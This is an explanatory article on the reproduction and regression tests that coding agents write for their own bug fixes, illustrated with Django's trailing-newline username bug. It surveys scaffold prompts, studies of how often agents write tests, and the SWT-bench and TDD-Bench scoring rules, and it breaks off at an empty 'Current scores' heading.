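# The tests coding agents write for their own bug fixes

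## Reproduction tests, regression tests and the four runs that check them

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software repository, edits its files and runs commands in a loop to complete a task. A typical task is to fix a bug that a user has reported. The agent looks for the cause, changes the code and often writes a short test along the way. The test should fail on the old code, which shows that the bug exists, and pass on the new code, which shows that the fix removes it.

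*Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair agent in use at Google. The engineers who review its patches strongly prefer a fix that comes with a test, because the test raises their confidence in the fix. But the same agent writes both, so if it misreads the bug report, the test may repeat the error and pass even though the fix is wrong. How much confidence the test justifies depends on which versions of the code it fails on, which it passes on, and why.

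### A bug in one character

The repository holds the project's source files, its tests and the record of past changes. The issue is the written report of the bug or request. The agent responds with a patch, a set of edits to the repository that make the fix and sometimes add a test. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and feedback.

Take a repository with a function `isValid`, which decides whether a string may serve as a username:

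```python
import re

def isValid(name):
    return re.match(r"^[\w.@+-]+$", name) is not None
```

The pattern permits letters, digits, the underscore and the characters `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. The `^` matches the start of the string and the `$` matches its end. Someone files an issue because `isValid` accepts "name" followed by a newline, the character that ends a line of text, written `\n` in Python. This happens because `$` in Python also matches just before a newline at the end of the string.

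This was a real bug in Django, a framework for building websites in Python, whose two username validators used exactly this pattern. Grosse reported it to the developers in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* and suggested a pattern that starts with `\A` and ends with `\Z`, which match only at the very start and the very end. The developers changed only the `$`, after one of them confirmed that `^` already rejects a newline at the front. The validators in Django's released source use `\Z` instead of `$`.

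The change that a project's developers actually merged for an issue is the reference fix (many papers write "gold fix" or "golden patch"). For `isValid`, the reference fix swaps `$` for `\Z`. An agent might solve the same issue in another way:

```python
def ends_with_newline(name):
    return name.endswith("\n")

def isValid(name):
    if ends_with_newline(name):
        return False
    return re.match(r"^[\w.@+-]+$", name) is not None
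```

This version is clumsier than the reference fix and adds an extra helper function, but it is correct because both versions of `isValid` accept and reject the same strings.

### What makes a test a reproduction test

A test for this bug needs only one line of substance:

```python
def test_trailing_newline():
    assert isValid("name\n") == False
```

The test has an input, `"name\n"`, and an oracle, the part of a test that decides what counts as correct. Here the oracle is the expected value `False`, and the `assert` statement raises an error if the comparison fails. The expected value comes from the issue, a request to reject such names. Copying the old code's output would have given `True`.

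The oracle also checks the function's behavior, not its implementation. A test that compared the pattern's text with Grosse's suggestion would fail on the fix Django merged, even though both patterns reject the same names.

A reproduction test is meant to fail because of the reported bug and to pass once the bug is gone. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) treats both properties as essential, the failure as evidence that the defect is present and the later pass as evidence that the patch is right. A regression test is one that developers keep in the repository to catch later changes that break working behaviour. Cheng and colleagues note that developers often add the reproduction test to the codebase along with the fix. It then serves as a regression test that would catch the bug if it returned. Many regression tests never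 reproduced a bug, though. For example, `assert isValid("name") == True` has always passed, but it would catch a future change that made the validator too strict.

The usual shorthand for a test that fails before a fix and passes after it is fail-to-pass, or F→P. Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *SWT-Bench*, a benchmark that scores generated tests against the developers' fix, give it a precise form. Let R be the repository with the bug and R∘X the same repository after a patch X. Write exec(t, R) for the result of running test t on R, which is either P (pass) or F (fail). Then t is fail-to-pass for X if

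exec(t, R) = F and exec(t, R∘X) = P.

The other three combinations are P→P, F→F and P→F. The definition refers to a fix X, so "fail-to-pass" has no meaning until one says whose fix X is. F covers every error that stops the test, including a syntax error in the test itself, whereas a reproduction test has to fail because of the bug.

### The four runs

Benchmarks for coding agents grade a fix with tests hidden from the agent, usually taken from the developers' merged change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this arrangement for one widely used set of 500 problems, which includes Django's newline bug. Each problem has some tests that fail on the unmodified code and pass after a correct fix, and others that pass both before and after, to check that the fix doesn't break unrelated functions. The model sees neither group, only the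 issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix.

With a hidden test, a reference fix, an agent's fix and an agent's test on the table, four runs describe how the agent did. Cheng and colleagues use them to sort the outcomes of an agent that writes a fix and a test together:

| Run | Wanted result | Can the agent make this run while it works? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden test on the agent's fix | pass | No |
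| Agent's test on the buggy code | fail | Yes |
| Agent's test on the agent's fix | pass | Yes |
| Agent's test on the reference fix | pass | No |

The run with the hidden tests checks the fix, and the other three runs check the agent's test. A fix that passes the hidden tests is called "plausible" rather than "correct", because the hidden tests may have missed something.

Outside a benchmark, an agent given an open issue can't do the two runs marked "No" because nobody has fixed the bug yet. There is no reference fix and no test from the developers' change. In a benchmark both exist, but the agent isn't allowed to see them. In either case, the agent can only run its own test on the buggy code and on its own fix.

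To run the test on the buggy code, the agent can write it before changing anything else. If the agent has already edited the source, it has to undo those edits temporarily. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), which proposes a method for strengthening an agent's test and fix together, includes prompts for doing this. The agent leaves the test in place, sets aside only the edited source files with `git stash push`, runs the test to confirm that it fails, and restores the edits with `git stash pop`.

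An agent can also run the repository's existing tests. Any test that an agent runs on its own patch is a self-test, whether the agent or the project's developers wrote it. The existing tests can show that the patch broke something, but passing them is weak evidence that it fixed the reported bug, because they also passed while the bug was present. Passing the tests that the agent could see but failing the hidden ones is usually called test overfitting.

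A single run can also mislead by chance. Some tests are flaky, meaning that they pass or fail at random on the same code, for instance because they depend on a network connection. A flaky test can fail on the buggy code and pass a minute later with no fix, so an agent that runs its test once before its fix and once after can wrongly conclude that the fix worked. For *SWE-sweep*, a benchmark in which agents look for unreported bugs, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each hidden test ten times on the reference fix and dropped every bug whose tests did not pass all ten times.

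### Five tests for the newline bug

Suppose that the agent has written the fix with `ends_with_newline`. The fix is right, so a hidden test that tries a name with a trailing newline passes on it, whatever test the agent writes. The other three runs depend on the agent's test. Here are five that it might have written:

| Test | Content | Buggy code | Agent's fix | Reference fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
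| Correct | `assert isValid("name\n") == False` | fail | pass | pass |
| Ordinary name | `assert isValid("name") == True` | pass | pass | pass |
| Bad import | loads `isValid` from a misspelt file name | fail | fail | fail |
| Buggy oracle | `assert isValid("name\n") == True` | pass | fail | fail |
| Helper import | loads `ends_with_newline`, then `assert ends_with_newline("name\n")` | fail | pass | fail |

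The ordinary-name test is a good regression test, but it provides no evidence about the bug. As Mündler and colleagues point out, a test that passes on the original code cannot reproduce the issue, and an agent can check for this without the reference fix by running the test before changing the code.

The bad import is more misleading if the agent stops there. The test fails on the buggy code, as a reproduction test should, but it crashes before it reaches `isValid`. One of the real cases that Filippelli and colleagues collected is a test for the astronomy library Astropy that failed before any test code ran, because the test runner did not recognise a command-line argument. Running such a test on the agent's fix reveals a problem, because the test still fails. But the failure does not show whether the fix or the test is wrong, and an agent that trusts the test may start changing a fix that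 was already correct.

The test with the buggy oracle uses the exact input from the issue, and only its expected value is wrong. An agent could write this test by running the old code and copying the output into the assertion. The test passes while the bug exists and fails once it is fixed, so keeping it in the repository would make a correct fix look like a regression.

The test that imports the helper fails on the buggy code because `ends_with_newline` does not exist there and Python raises an `ImportError`. It passes on the agent's fix, where the function exists. The agent sees the same sequence of results as for the correct test, even though this test never calls `isValid`. If the agent deleted the two lines of `isValid` that use the helper but left the helper in the file, the bug would return and the test would still pass. The error message could have revealed the problem, since the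 correct test fails on the buggy code with an `AssertionError` about the value of `isValid("name\n")`, but a check that looks only for "fail, then pass" ignores the message.

The helper test fails on the reference fix with the same `ImportError` as on the buggy code, so this run catches it. But a test that checks the bug properly can also fail this run. If the helper test had also asserted that `isValid("name\n")` is `False`, it would have checked the bug properly but still failed on the reference fix, which has no function with the helper's name.

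### Candidate tests and plausible tests

Cheng and colleagues have separate names for what the agent can establish and what the benchmark can. A candidate test fails on the buggy code and passes on the agent's own fix. A plausible test fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix. In the notation above, with A for the agent's fix and G for the reference fix:

- candidate: exec(t, R) = F and exec(t, R∘A) = P
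- plausible: exec(t, R) = F and exec(t, R∘G) = P

Candidate and plausible tests must meet the same condition on the buggy code, but their other conditions differ, so a test can be one without being the other. The correct test in the table is both. The helper import is a candidate test but not a plausible one. A test could also be plausible without being a candidate. Suppose the agent had written a bad fix that strips the newline from the name before matching it against the pattern. `isValid("name\n")` would still return `True`, so the correct test would fail on that fix. It would then not be a candidate, though it would still be plausible, and its failure would be useful to the agent.

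Cheng and colleagues say that nobody knows at deployment whether a test is plausible, because checking requires a reference fix. It is only possible to tell whether the test is a candidate, and in their trials only about half of the candidate tests were plausible.

A candidate test can fail on the reference fix for subtler reasons than a missing function. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy printed certain fractions without the brackets around the denominator, which changed their mathematical meaning. The reference fix corrects the faulty type check. A wrong fix leaves the check alone and simplifies the expression so that the problematic form never occurs. A test whose oracle is the simplified expression, written out in full, fails on the buggy code, passes on the wrong fix and fails on the reference fix. An agent with that wrong fix and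 that test would see the test fail before the fix and pass after it, as expected, even though the fix and the test are wrong in the same way.

A plausible test can also pass on a wrong fix. Django had two username validators with the newline bug, one for ASCII names and one for Unicode names. Suppose an agent repaired and tested only the ASCII validator. Its test would fail on the buggy code and pass on both the agent's fix and the reference fix, as it should, but the Unicode validator would still accept newlines. A hidden test that tries the Unicode validator would fail on the agent's fix. The four runs include the hidden test on the agent's fix because the agent's test can pass on the reference fix even when the agent's own fix is wrong.

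Hidden tests can have the same faults. OpenAI found one that imports a helper from the developers' fix, in a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the hidden tests import it by name, so a valid fix without that function fails with an `ImportError`. Reviewers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently and found tests that enforce such implementation details in 35.5% of them. The rate across the whole benchmark could be a good deal lower, because the audit covered only problems on which a model struggled. Lieret and colleagues required that any reasonable fix pass the hidden tests in their benchmark. They excluded bugs whose tests were too strict, such as tests that checked the exact wording of an error message introduced by the reference fix.

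## What agents write and run while they fix a bug

Whether an agent runs its own test on both the buggy code and the fixed code depends on the model and the scaffold's instructions. Four scaffolds that researchers often use, SWE-agent, Agentless, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, include a step for reproducing the bug. But at that step the agent often writes a throwaway script that a project could not keep as a test.

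### Running a script before and after the fix

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early scaffold for this work, which gives a language model a command line with special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. The first tip in its prompt is to start by replicating the bug. If the issue contains code that triggers the bug, the agent should re-create that code and run it, then run the same script again after attempting a fix. Yang and colleagues wrote the tips by hand after reading practice runs to see where the agent had gone wrong.

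The prompt also contains a worked example of fixing a rounding bug in the Python library marshmallow. Before the fix, a script called `reproduce.py` prints 344. After editing the code, the agent runs the script again and gets 345. It concludes that the rounding is now right, deletes the script and submits the change.

Yang and colleagues tried this mainly with GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 12.5% of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from 12 Python projects. In every successful run, the agent started by either creating a file for a script to reproduce the bug or searching for the faulty code. From about the fifth step, it mostly alternated between editing code and running it.

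The agent did not always run the script before the fix, though. Yang and colleagues describe one run on an issue in requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The library garbled the name of the request method, so the server returned a "not found" error. The agent located the faulty line, edited it, and only then wrote `reproduce_issue.py`, which sent a request and printed the status code 200, meaning success. The fix passed the hidden tests. But in the listed steps, the agent never ran the script on the old code, so it had no evidence that the script would have triggered the bug.

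### Scripts that print and tests that assert

For the username validator, a script in the style of the marshmallow example needs one line after the import:

```python
print(isValid("name\n"))
```

The script prints `True` on the buggy code and `False` on a correct fix. It has an input but no oracle, so the agent supplies one by reading the output and deciding that `False` is the right answer. The assertion `assert isValid("name\n") == False` includes that decision in the code.

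The two also differ in their exit code, the number that a program hands back to the system when it ends, with zero meaning that nothing went wrong. The printing script exits with zero on both versions of the validator. The assertion raises an error on the buggy code, so the exit code is not zero and a test runner can report the failure without anyone reading the output. Under the definition of fail-to-pass given earlier, the printing script passes on the buggy code and so isn't fail-to-pass for any fix, even though a reader can see the bug in its output. (It would be different for a bug that crashes the program, because then even a script with no assertion fails before the fix.)

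Printing is a sensible way to explore because the agent can see what a function returns without first committing to an expected value. But the finished script doesn't show which output is correct. A developer who runs it a year later and sees `False` has to go back to the issue to find out whether that is the right result.

Some printed messages are even less informative. *DARS* (2025), a scaffold that explores several possible actions at a time, prompts the agent to write a reproduction script with messages such as `print("Script completed successfully.")`. If a script calls `isValid("name\n")` and then prints this message, the message also appears when the code is still buggy, because the bug produces a wrong value but doesn't stop the program.

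### Agentless and its three messages

A script can also print a verdict instead of a value, as in *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024). Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, distinguish pipelines, whose designers fix the order of the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model picks its next action based on the results so far. By that definition Agentless is a pipeline rather than an agent, and the model cannot skip writing a reproduction test.

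Xia and colleagues showed the model an example test that prints one of three messages. Adapted to the username bug, the format looks like this:

```python
def test_trailing_newline():
    try:
        result = isValid("name\n")
    except Exception:
        print("Other issues")
        return
    if result == False:
        print("Issue resolved")
    else:
        print("Issue reproduced")
```

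For each issue, GPT-4o wrote 40 tests meant to reproduce it. Agentless ran them on the unmodified repository and kept only those that printed "Issue reproduced". This rules out a test that crashes while calling `isValid`, which prints "Other issues", and a test with a misspelt import, which prints nothing. A filter that checked only for a nonzero exit code would have kept the test with the misspelt import. Agentless then removed comments and other superficial differences from the remaining tests and chose the one that occurred most often.

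Agentless used the chosen test to help select a fix from 40 candidate patches. It first ran the project's existing tests and kept the patches that broke the fewest. Among these, it kept the ones on which the chosen test printed "Issue resolved", or ignored that test if no patch achieved this. It then chose a fix by majority vote among the remaining patches.

Xia and colleagues also ran the chosen tests on the reference fix, which the developers wrote. Of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, 213 had a test that printed "Issue reproduced" on the buggy code. Only 94 of those tests (44%) printed "Issue resolved" on the reference fix, even though all 213 had passed a stricter filter than just failing on the buggy code. A patch identical to the reference fix would have failed the other 119. Xia and colleagues attribute part of the drop to issues that don't contain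 enough information to determine the correct behaviour. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and later models may do better.

### The current instructions in OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent

OpenHands is an open-source scaffold whose task prompt divides the work into phases. *OS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for moving code between operating systems, reprints a copy of the prompt. In that copy, the agent first rewords the issue in clearer terms, then works out how to run the project's existing tests. After making the fix, it reruns its reproduction script and the existing tests related to the code it changed. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* uses a prompt with similar phases. Before editing the source, the agent has to explain how its test reproduces the issue. After making the fix, it expands the test script with edge cases, which are unusual inputs that a fix might not handle.

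Both prompts include an instruction to revise the implementation until all tests pass, which is good advice only if the tests are right.

*OS-Bench* also assures the agent in its prompt that the user has already made all necessary changes to the test files, so the agent need not touch them. *CodeScout* (2026) and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reprint the OpenHands system prompt, which includes an instruction to delete temporary files once the fix works. An agent that follows these instructions leaves no test behind, even if it wrote a good reproduction script.

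mini-SWE-agent is a much smaller scaffold, in which the model works through an ordinary command line and nothing else. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, describe its advice on testing as a single sentence: "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust." But *Lita* (2025), which proposes a scaffold with fewer instructions, quotes a configuration file from mini-SWE-agent in which this sentence is one step of a recommended workflow. Earlier steps are to create a script that reproduces the issue and to run it again after the edit. A model that writes tests in mini-SWE-agent may therefore be following advice, not acting on its own initiative. *Lita* objects to such workflows on the grounds that they constrain the agent's actions and may leak information about the task.

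For SWE-bench tasks, mini-SWE-agent's prompt also tells the agent to edit only non-test files and not to change tests, so an agent that leaves no test behind may be following instructions. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow a repository's rules for contributors, had to replace these instructions. It lets the agent edit test files and requires it to add or update tests in the project's own test files if its change alters behaviour.

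### Six models on the same 500 issues

Chen and colleagues studied how often agents write tests under such instructions and what they put in them. They analysed 5,000 runs of mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 problems that includes Django's newline bug. They downloaded public records of 3,000 of these runs, in which six models each attempted every problem once, and produced the other 2,000 themselves with altered prompts. Each of the six was the best model in its family on a public leaderboard in December 2025. Agents have improved since then. Jiang and colleagues report that systems built on Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of the issues in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models may test their fixes differently.

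Chen and colleagues identified test files by name. A program searched each run's log for commands that wrote a complete Python file, kept the files whose names started with `test` or ended in `_test.py` or `tests.py`, and counted each file path once per task. This rule would miss SWE-agent's `reproduce.py`. It also misses code that the agent runs directly from the command line without saving it, and any use of the project's existing tests.

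| Model | Issues resolved | Tasks with a new test file | Test files per such task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 3.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 1.58 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.60 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 5.20 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.67 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resolved nearly the same share of issues, but Claude wrote test files on 418 tasks and GPT-5.2 on only 12 (2.4%). The three models with the lowest resolution rates wrote test files most often. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that tests do harm. GPT-5.2 could also have tested its fixes with checks that the file search cannot detect.

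Comparing solved and unsolved issues for the same model removes some of those differences. Claude wrote test files on 84.9% of the issues it solved and 79.7% of those it didn't. For Kimi the figures were 97.5% and 97.8%. DeepSeek had the largest gap, at 92.3% and 82.5%. When they wrote any test files, all six models wrote more on average for the issues they failed to solve. An agent may well write more files because it is stuck, and these comparisons can't separate the effect of writing tests from the difficulty of the issue either.

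The timing and the number of reruns fit that explanation. In runs with test files, agents wrote the first one on average 41% of the way through when they solved the issue and 37% when they did not. They wrote the last one at 78% and 80%, respectively. Agents ran their test files 4.82 times per solved issue and 6.45 times per unsolved issue.

These figures don't show whether the agent ran its test before the fix, because a file's position in the run doesn't reveal whether the agent had already edited the source. The number of runs per file is better evidence, since an agent needs to run a test twice to see it fail before the fix and pass after it. Chen and colleagues found averages of only 1.44 runs per test file on solved issues and 1.69 on unsolved ones, so agents probably didn't run many of the files both before and after the fix. These averages are somewhat too low, because the researchers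 counted a command as a single run even if it ran several files or ran one file several times.

About a fifth of these runs ended with a nonzero exit code. The share was around 8 to 12% for Claude and Gemini and 21 to 31% for Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek. A script that prints a wrong value also exits with zero, so the fix may have failed even when the exit code is zero. A nonzero code could come from a failed assertion, a missing package or another command in the same step.

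### What the test files contain

Chen and colleagues also counted the statements in 8,041 test files from five of the models, leaving out GPT-5.2 because it had written so few. They found 8,796 assertions and 44,196 print statements that display a value from the running program, or about five prints for every assertion. They excluded prints of fixed text, such as "Script completed successfully."

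Every model wrote more prints than assertions, on both solved and unsolved issues. On the issues it solved, Claude wrote an average of 20 prints and 5 assertions per task with test files. Gemini wrote the fewest, with 4.3 prints and 1.5 assertions. MiniMax averaged almost 40 prints and fewer than 5 assertions on the issues it failed to solve. Depending on the model, 70.1 to 77.9% of the prints displayed results, intermediate values or the fields of an object. Others reported errors or whether an operation had succeeded, and a few gave summaries such as the length of a list. Many of these tests are therefore closer to the marshmallow script than to a regression test. The agent uses them to see what the code does and has to judge the output itself.

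Across the five models, 51.5 to 59.7% of the assertions required an exact value or structure, as in `assert output == expected`. About a fifth checked a property, such as whether a dictionary contains a certain key, and slightly fewer checked only that something exists or has the right type. Another 3.5 to 9.2% allowed a range or an approximate value, or checked for a particular exception.

An exact value makes an assertion strict, which is useful only if the value is correct. The correct test for the newline bug and the test with the buggy oracle both compare `isValid("name\n")` with an exact value, so Chen and colleagues would put them in the same category. Their categories are based on the form of the statement and don't show whether the agent took the expected value from the issue, the old code's output or its own new code.

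### Asking for more tests or fewer

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts to tell GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file that runs. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they replaced the testing advice with an instruction not to write new test files or scripts. Each model attempted the same 500 issues once more. In the table, "changed as asked" is the share of tasks on which the model switched from writing no test file to writing one, or the reverse. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals for the change in the resolution rate, in percentage points. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

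| Model | Instruction | Changed as asked | Resolved before and after | Interval | Input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | no new tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | no new tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

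No change in the number of resolved issues was statistically significant. Resource use changed much more. GPT-5.2 wrote 19.8% more output tokens and solved the same number of issues, while Kimi made 35.4% fewer calls to the model and read about half as much text. Gemini's resource use barely changed, although it had already been writing test files on most tasks.

The intervals are too wide to conclude that the tests were a waste of tokens. Kimi's extends to a loss of 6.4 points, or 32 of the 500 issues, and DeepSeek's to a loss of 29 issues. Both models solved fewer issues when they had to do without new tests, and Chen and colleagues say that their results do not establish equal effectiveness. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it solved 28 issues it had previously failed and failed 49 it had previously solved, a net loss of 21. It made up 12 of these on the remaining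 tasks, which reduced its overall loss to 9. The comparison isn't clean, because the model's own behaviour determined which tasks fell into which group, but it is a reason not to treat the result as zero.

GPT-5.2 solved the same number of issues with the new prompt as with the old one, but it solved 27 that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. The instruction to write tests may have helped on some issues and hurt on others. The changes may also be due to chance, since a model can solve an issue on one attempt and fail it on the next with the same prompt. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per issue, so they cannot separate these explanations. For some models, the version of mini-SWE-agent or the service that supplied the model also differed between the old and new runs.

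In runs without new test files, the agents could still use the project's existing tests and check their work with code typed directly into the command line. The experiment therefore compares different ways of testing a fix, and a model that loses one of them can partly make up for it with the others.

Chen and colleagues also didn't measure whether the agents' tests failed before the fix and passed after it, using either the agent's fix or the reference fix. They counted a file as a test based on its name, whether it reproduced the bug, crashed on an import or only printed a value. If most of the extra files GPT-5.2 wrote were of little use, the number of bugs it fixed would have stayed flat even if a good reproduction test helps a lot.

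## SWT-bench: scoring a test against the developers' fix

Checking whether an agent's test reproduces the bug requires running it on the reference fix, not just counting test files. SWT-bench, which Mündler and colleagues published in 2024, does this for almost 2,000 real issues in Python projects.

### Turning a repair benchmark around

SWE-bench gives an agent an issue and uses the developers' tests to grade its fix. SWT-bench has the agent write the tests instead, and uses the developers' fix to grade them. Mündler and colleagues point out that any repair benchmark with a known correct fix can be converted the same way.

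SWE-bench collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) from 12 popular projects. It kept those that developers had merged, that resolved an issue and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of these because the developers' own tests did not pass reliably on the reference fix, for example due to flakiness or timeouts. SWT-bench consists of the remaining 1,983.

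The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the reference fix or the developers' tests. It can run any command before submitting a patch that adds tests or edits existing ones. Mündler and colleagues turned repair agents into test writers with small changes to the prompt, such as replacing "solve the issue" with "create unit tests that cover the issue".

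Most researchers use one of two subsets. SWT-bench Lite has 276 issues and exists mainly to save money. SWT-bench Verified is the counterpart of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 problems described earlier. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group, 93 software developers checked those problems. Three of them reviewed each one to make sure that the issue was clear and the project developers' tests were appropriate. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are still faulty. A clear issue matters at least as much for writing a test as for writing a fix, because the test's expected value has to come from the issue.

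### When an issue counts as reproduced

An agent may submit several tests for one issue. Call this set T, and let R be the buggy repository and G the reference fix, as before. The issue counts as reproduced if

- exec(t, R) = F for at least one test t in T, and
- exec(t, R∘G) = P for every test t in T.

The success rate is the share of issues that meet both conditions. If an agent submits a single test, success means that the test is plausible. If it submits several, one test that fails on the reference fix makes the whole issue count as a failure. For example, if an agent submits the correct test for the newline bug along with the test that imports `ends_with_newline`, the first reproduces the bug, but the second crashes on the reference fix, so the agent gets no credit.

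This second condition lowers current agents' success rates considerably. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to issues from projects in eight programming languages. The best system was Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. On 89.1% of 340 issues, it wrote at least one test that failed on the buggy code. On 79.4%, at least one of those tests also passed on the reference fix. Its success rate was only 65.3%, because on 14% of issues it wrote such a test but another of its tests still failed after the fix.

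The failing test may be one the agent didn't write. In an issue from Catch2, a testing framework for C++, all four of the agent's new tests passed on the reference fix. But Catch2 has an existing test that runs many tests together and compares their output with a saved copy. The new tests changed that output, so the existing test failed and the agent got no credit for the issue. A developer could have fixed this by updating the saved copy. The rule is still generally reasonable, because a test that fails on correct code can mislead an agent.

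### Change coverage

SWT-bench also measures how much of the changed code the tests reach. Let D be the lines that the reference fix removes or modifies in the old code, and A the lines that it adds or modifies in the new code. Both sets include only executable lines, meaning lines that the existing tests or the developers' new tests run, so comments and documentation drop out. Let E be the project's existing tests, and write n(S, l, R) for the number of times that line l runs when the tests in S run on R. The change coverage of T is

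ΔC = ( |{l ∈ D : n(E∪T, l, R) > n(E, l, R)}| + |{l ∈ A : n(E∪T, l, R∘G) > n(E, l, R∘G)}| ) / ( |D| + |A| )

A changed line counts as covered if it runs more often with the agent's tests than without them, even if the existing tests already reach it.

The reference fix for `isValid` modifies one line, so D and A contain one line each. The tests from the first section would score as follows, if each is in its own file:

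| Submitted tests | Reproduced | Change coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | yes | 100% |
| Correct and ordinary name | yes | 100% |
| Correct and helper import | no | 100% |
| Ordinary name | no | 100% |
| Buggy oracle | no | 100% |
| Helper import | no | 0% |

Coverage doesn't depend on whether a test's oracle is correct. The test that expects `True` for `"name\n"` runs the changed line just as the correct test does. Kusama and colleagues found that the tests Claude Opus 5 wrote for issues it failed to reproduce still covered 37.4% of the changed lines on average, compared with 58.9% for issues it reproduced. The developers' own tests average 72.0% on SWT-bench Lite, so 100% is not the standard to expect.

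The metric does show when a successful test is incomplete. Suppose the project had one function for ASCII names and another for Unicode names, and the reference fix corrected a line in each. A test of only the ASCII function would count as a success but have 50% coverage.

### TDD-Bench Verified

*TDD-Bench Verified* (Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues at IBM, 2024) combines the two measurements into one score. TDD stands for test-driven development, the practice of writing a test before the code that should pass it. The benchmark keeps 449 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers dropped 7 because they could not recreate the software environment, and 44 because the developers' tests either weren't fail-to-pass for the reference fix or ran none of the lines it changed.

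For each issue, the score is a product f · a. The factor f is 1 if at least one submitted test fails on the buggy code and all of them pass on the reference fix, and 0 otherwise. The factor a is the share of deleted and added lines that the tests run:

a = ( |D ∩ run(T, R)| + |A ∩ run(T, R∘G)| ) / ( |D| + |A| )

Here run(T, R) is the set of lines that the tests execute on R. The benchmark's overall score is the average of f · a over all issues, times 100. In the example, f · a would be 0.5 for a test that covers only the ASCII function, and 0 for the test with the buggy oracle, despite its full coverage.

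The two benchmarks also differ in which tests they run. SWT-bench may run a whole test file, while TDD-Bench Verified runs only the tests that the agent added or changed (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2026, *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*). TDD-Bench Verified can therefore measure the coverage of those tests directly, without subtracting what the existing tests cover.

Coverage can differ between tests that both fail before the reference fix and pass after it. In one Django issue, fields were treated as equal if two models had inherited them from the same abstract model. GPT-4o wrote a test that checks that the fields are unequal and have different hashes (numbers that Python uses to look up objects). The developers' test also checks how the fields sort. Both tests fail before the fix and pass after it, but coverage is 0.71 for GPT-4o's test and 0.96 for the developers' test.

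Such differences barely affected the overall results, because tests that reproduced the issue usually covered over 90% of the changed lines. GPT-4o reproduced 23.6% of the issues and scored 22.6.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Mündler and colleagues compared several systems on SWT-bench Lite, all using GPT-4. LIBRO, a dedicated test generator that writes several tests and picks one whose error matches the issue, reproduced 14.1% of the issues. SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues had built for repair, reproduced 15.9%, or 18.5% when the prompt also told it to run its tests before submitting them. Two other repair agents, Aider (12.7%) and AutoCodeRover (9.1%), did worse than LIBRO, although the result is often summed up as repair agents beating dedicated test generators.

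By the end of the year, SWE-agent had also lost its lead to Auto-TDD, a system by Ahmed and colleagues. Auto-TDD calls a model three times in a fixed order, to choose a test file, find the functions that the issue mentions and write the test. On the same 276 issues, it wrote fail-to-pass tests for 60, compared with 53 for the better version of SWE-agent.

Mündler and colleagues then tested whether such weak tests could still help pick out good fixes. They had SWE-agent write both a fix and tests for each issue, and discarded every fix that failed any of those tests. Of the remaining fixes, 47.8% passed the hidden tests, more than twice the share without the filter. The filter doesn't require a reference fix, so an agent could use it on an open issue.

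However, the filter kept only 20% of the correct fixes, and more than half of the fixes it kept were wrong. The share of correct fixes could also double only because it started low. If 80% of an agent's fixes are already right, filtering can raise that share by at most a quarter, to 100%.

In the same experiments, issues that were easy to fix were not reliably easy to test. SWE-agent fixed 50 of the 276 issues and reproduced 44, but did both on only 7. If the two had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been about 8 (44 × 50 / 276). This lack of a link concerns individual issues. LogicStar, where one of the benchmark's authors works, reports in *Introducing the SWT-Bench Leaderboard!* (2024) that systems that are better at fixing tend to be better at testing. The overlap was also measured when agents failed most issues at both tasks, whereas an agent that succeeds on 80% of issues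 at each task must succeed at both on at least 60%.

### Current scores

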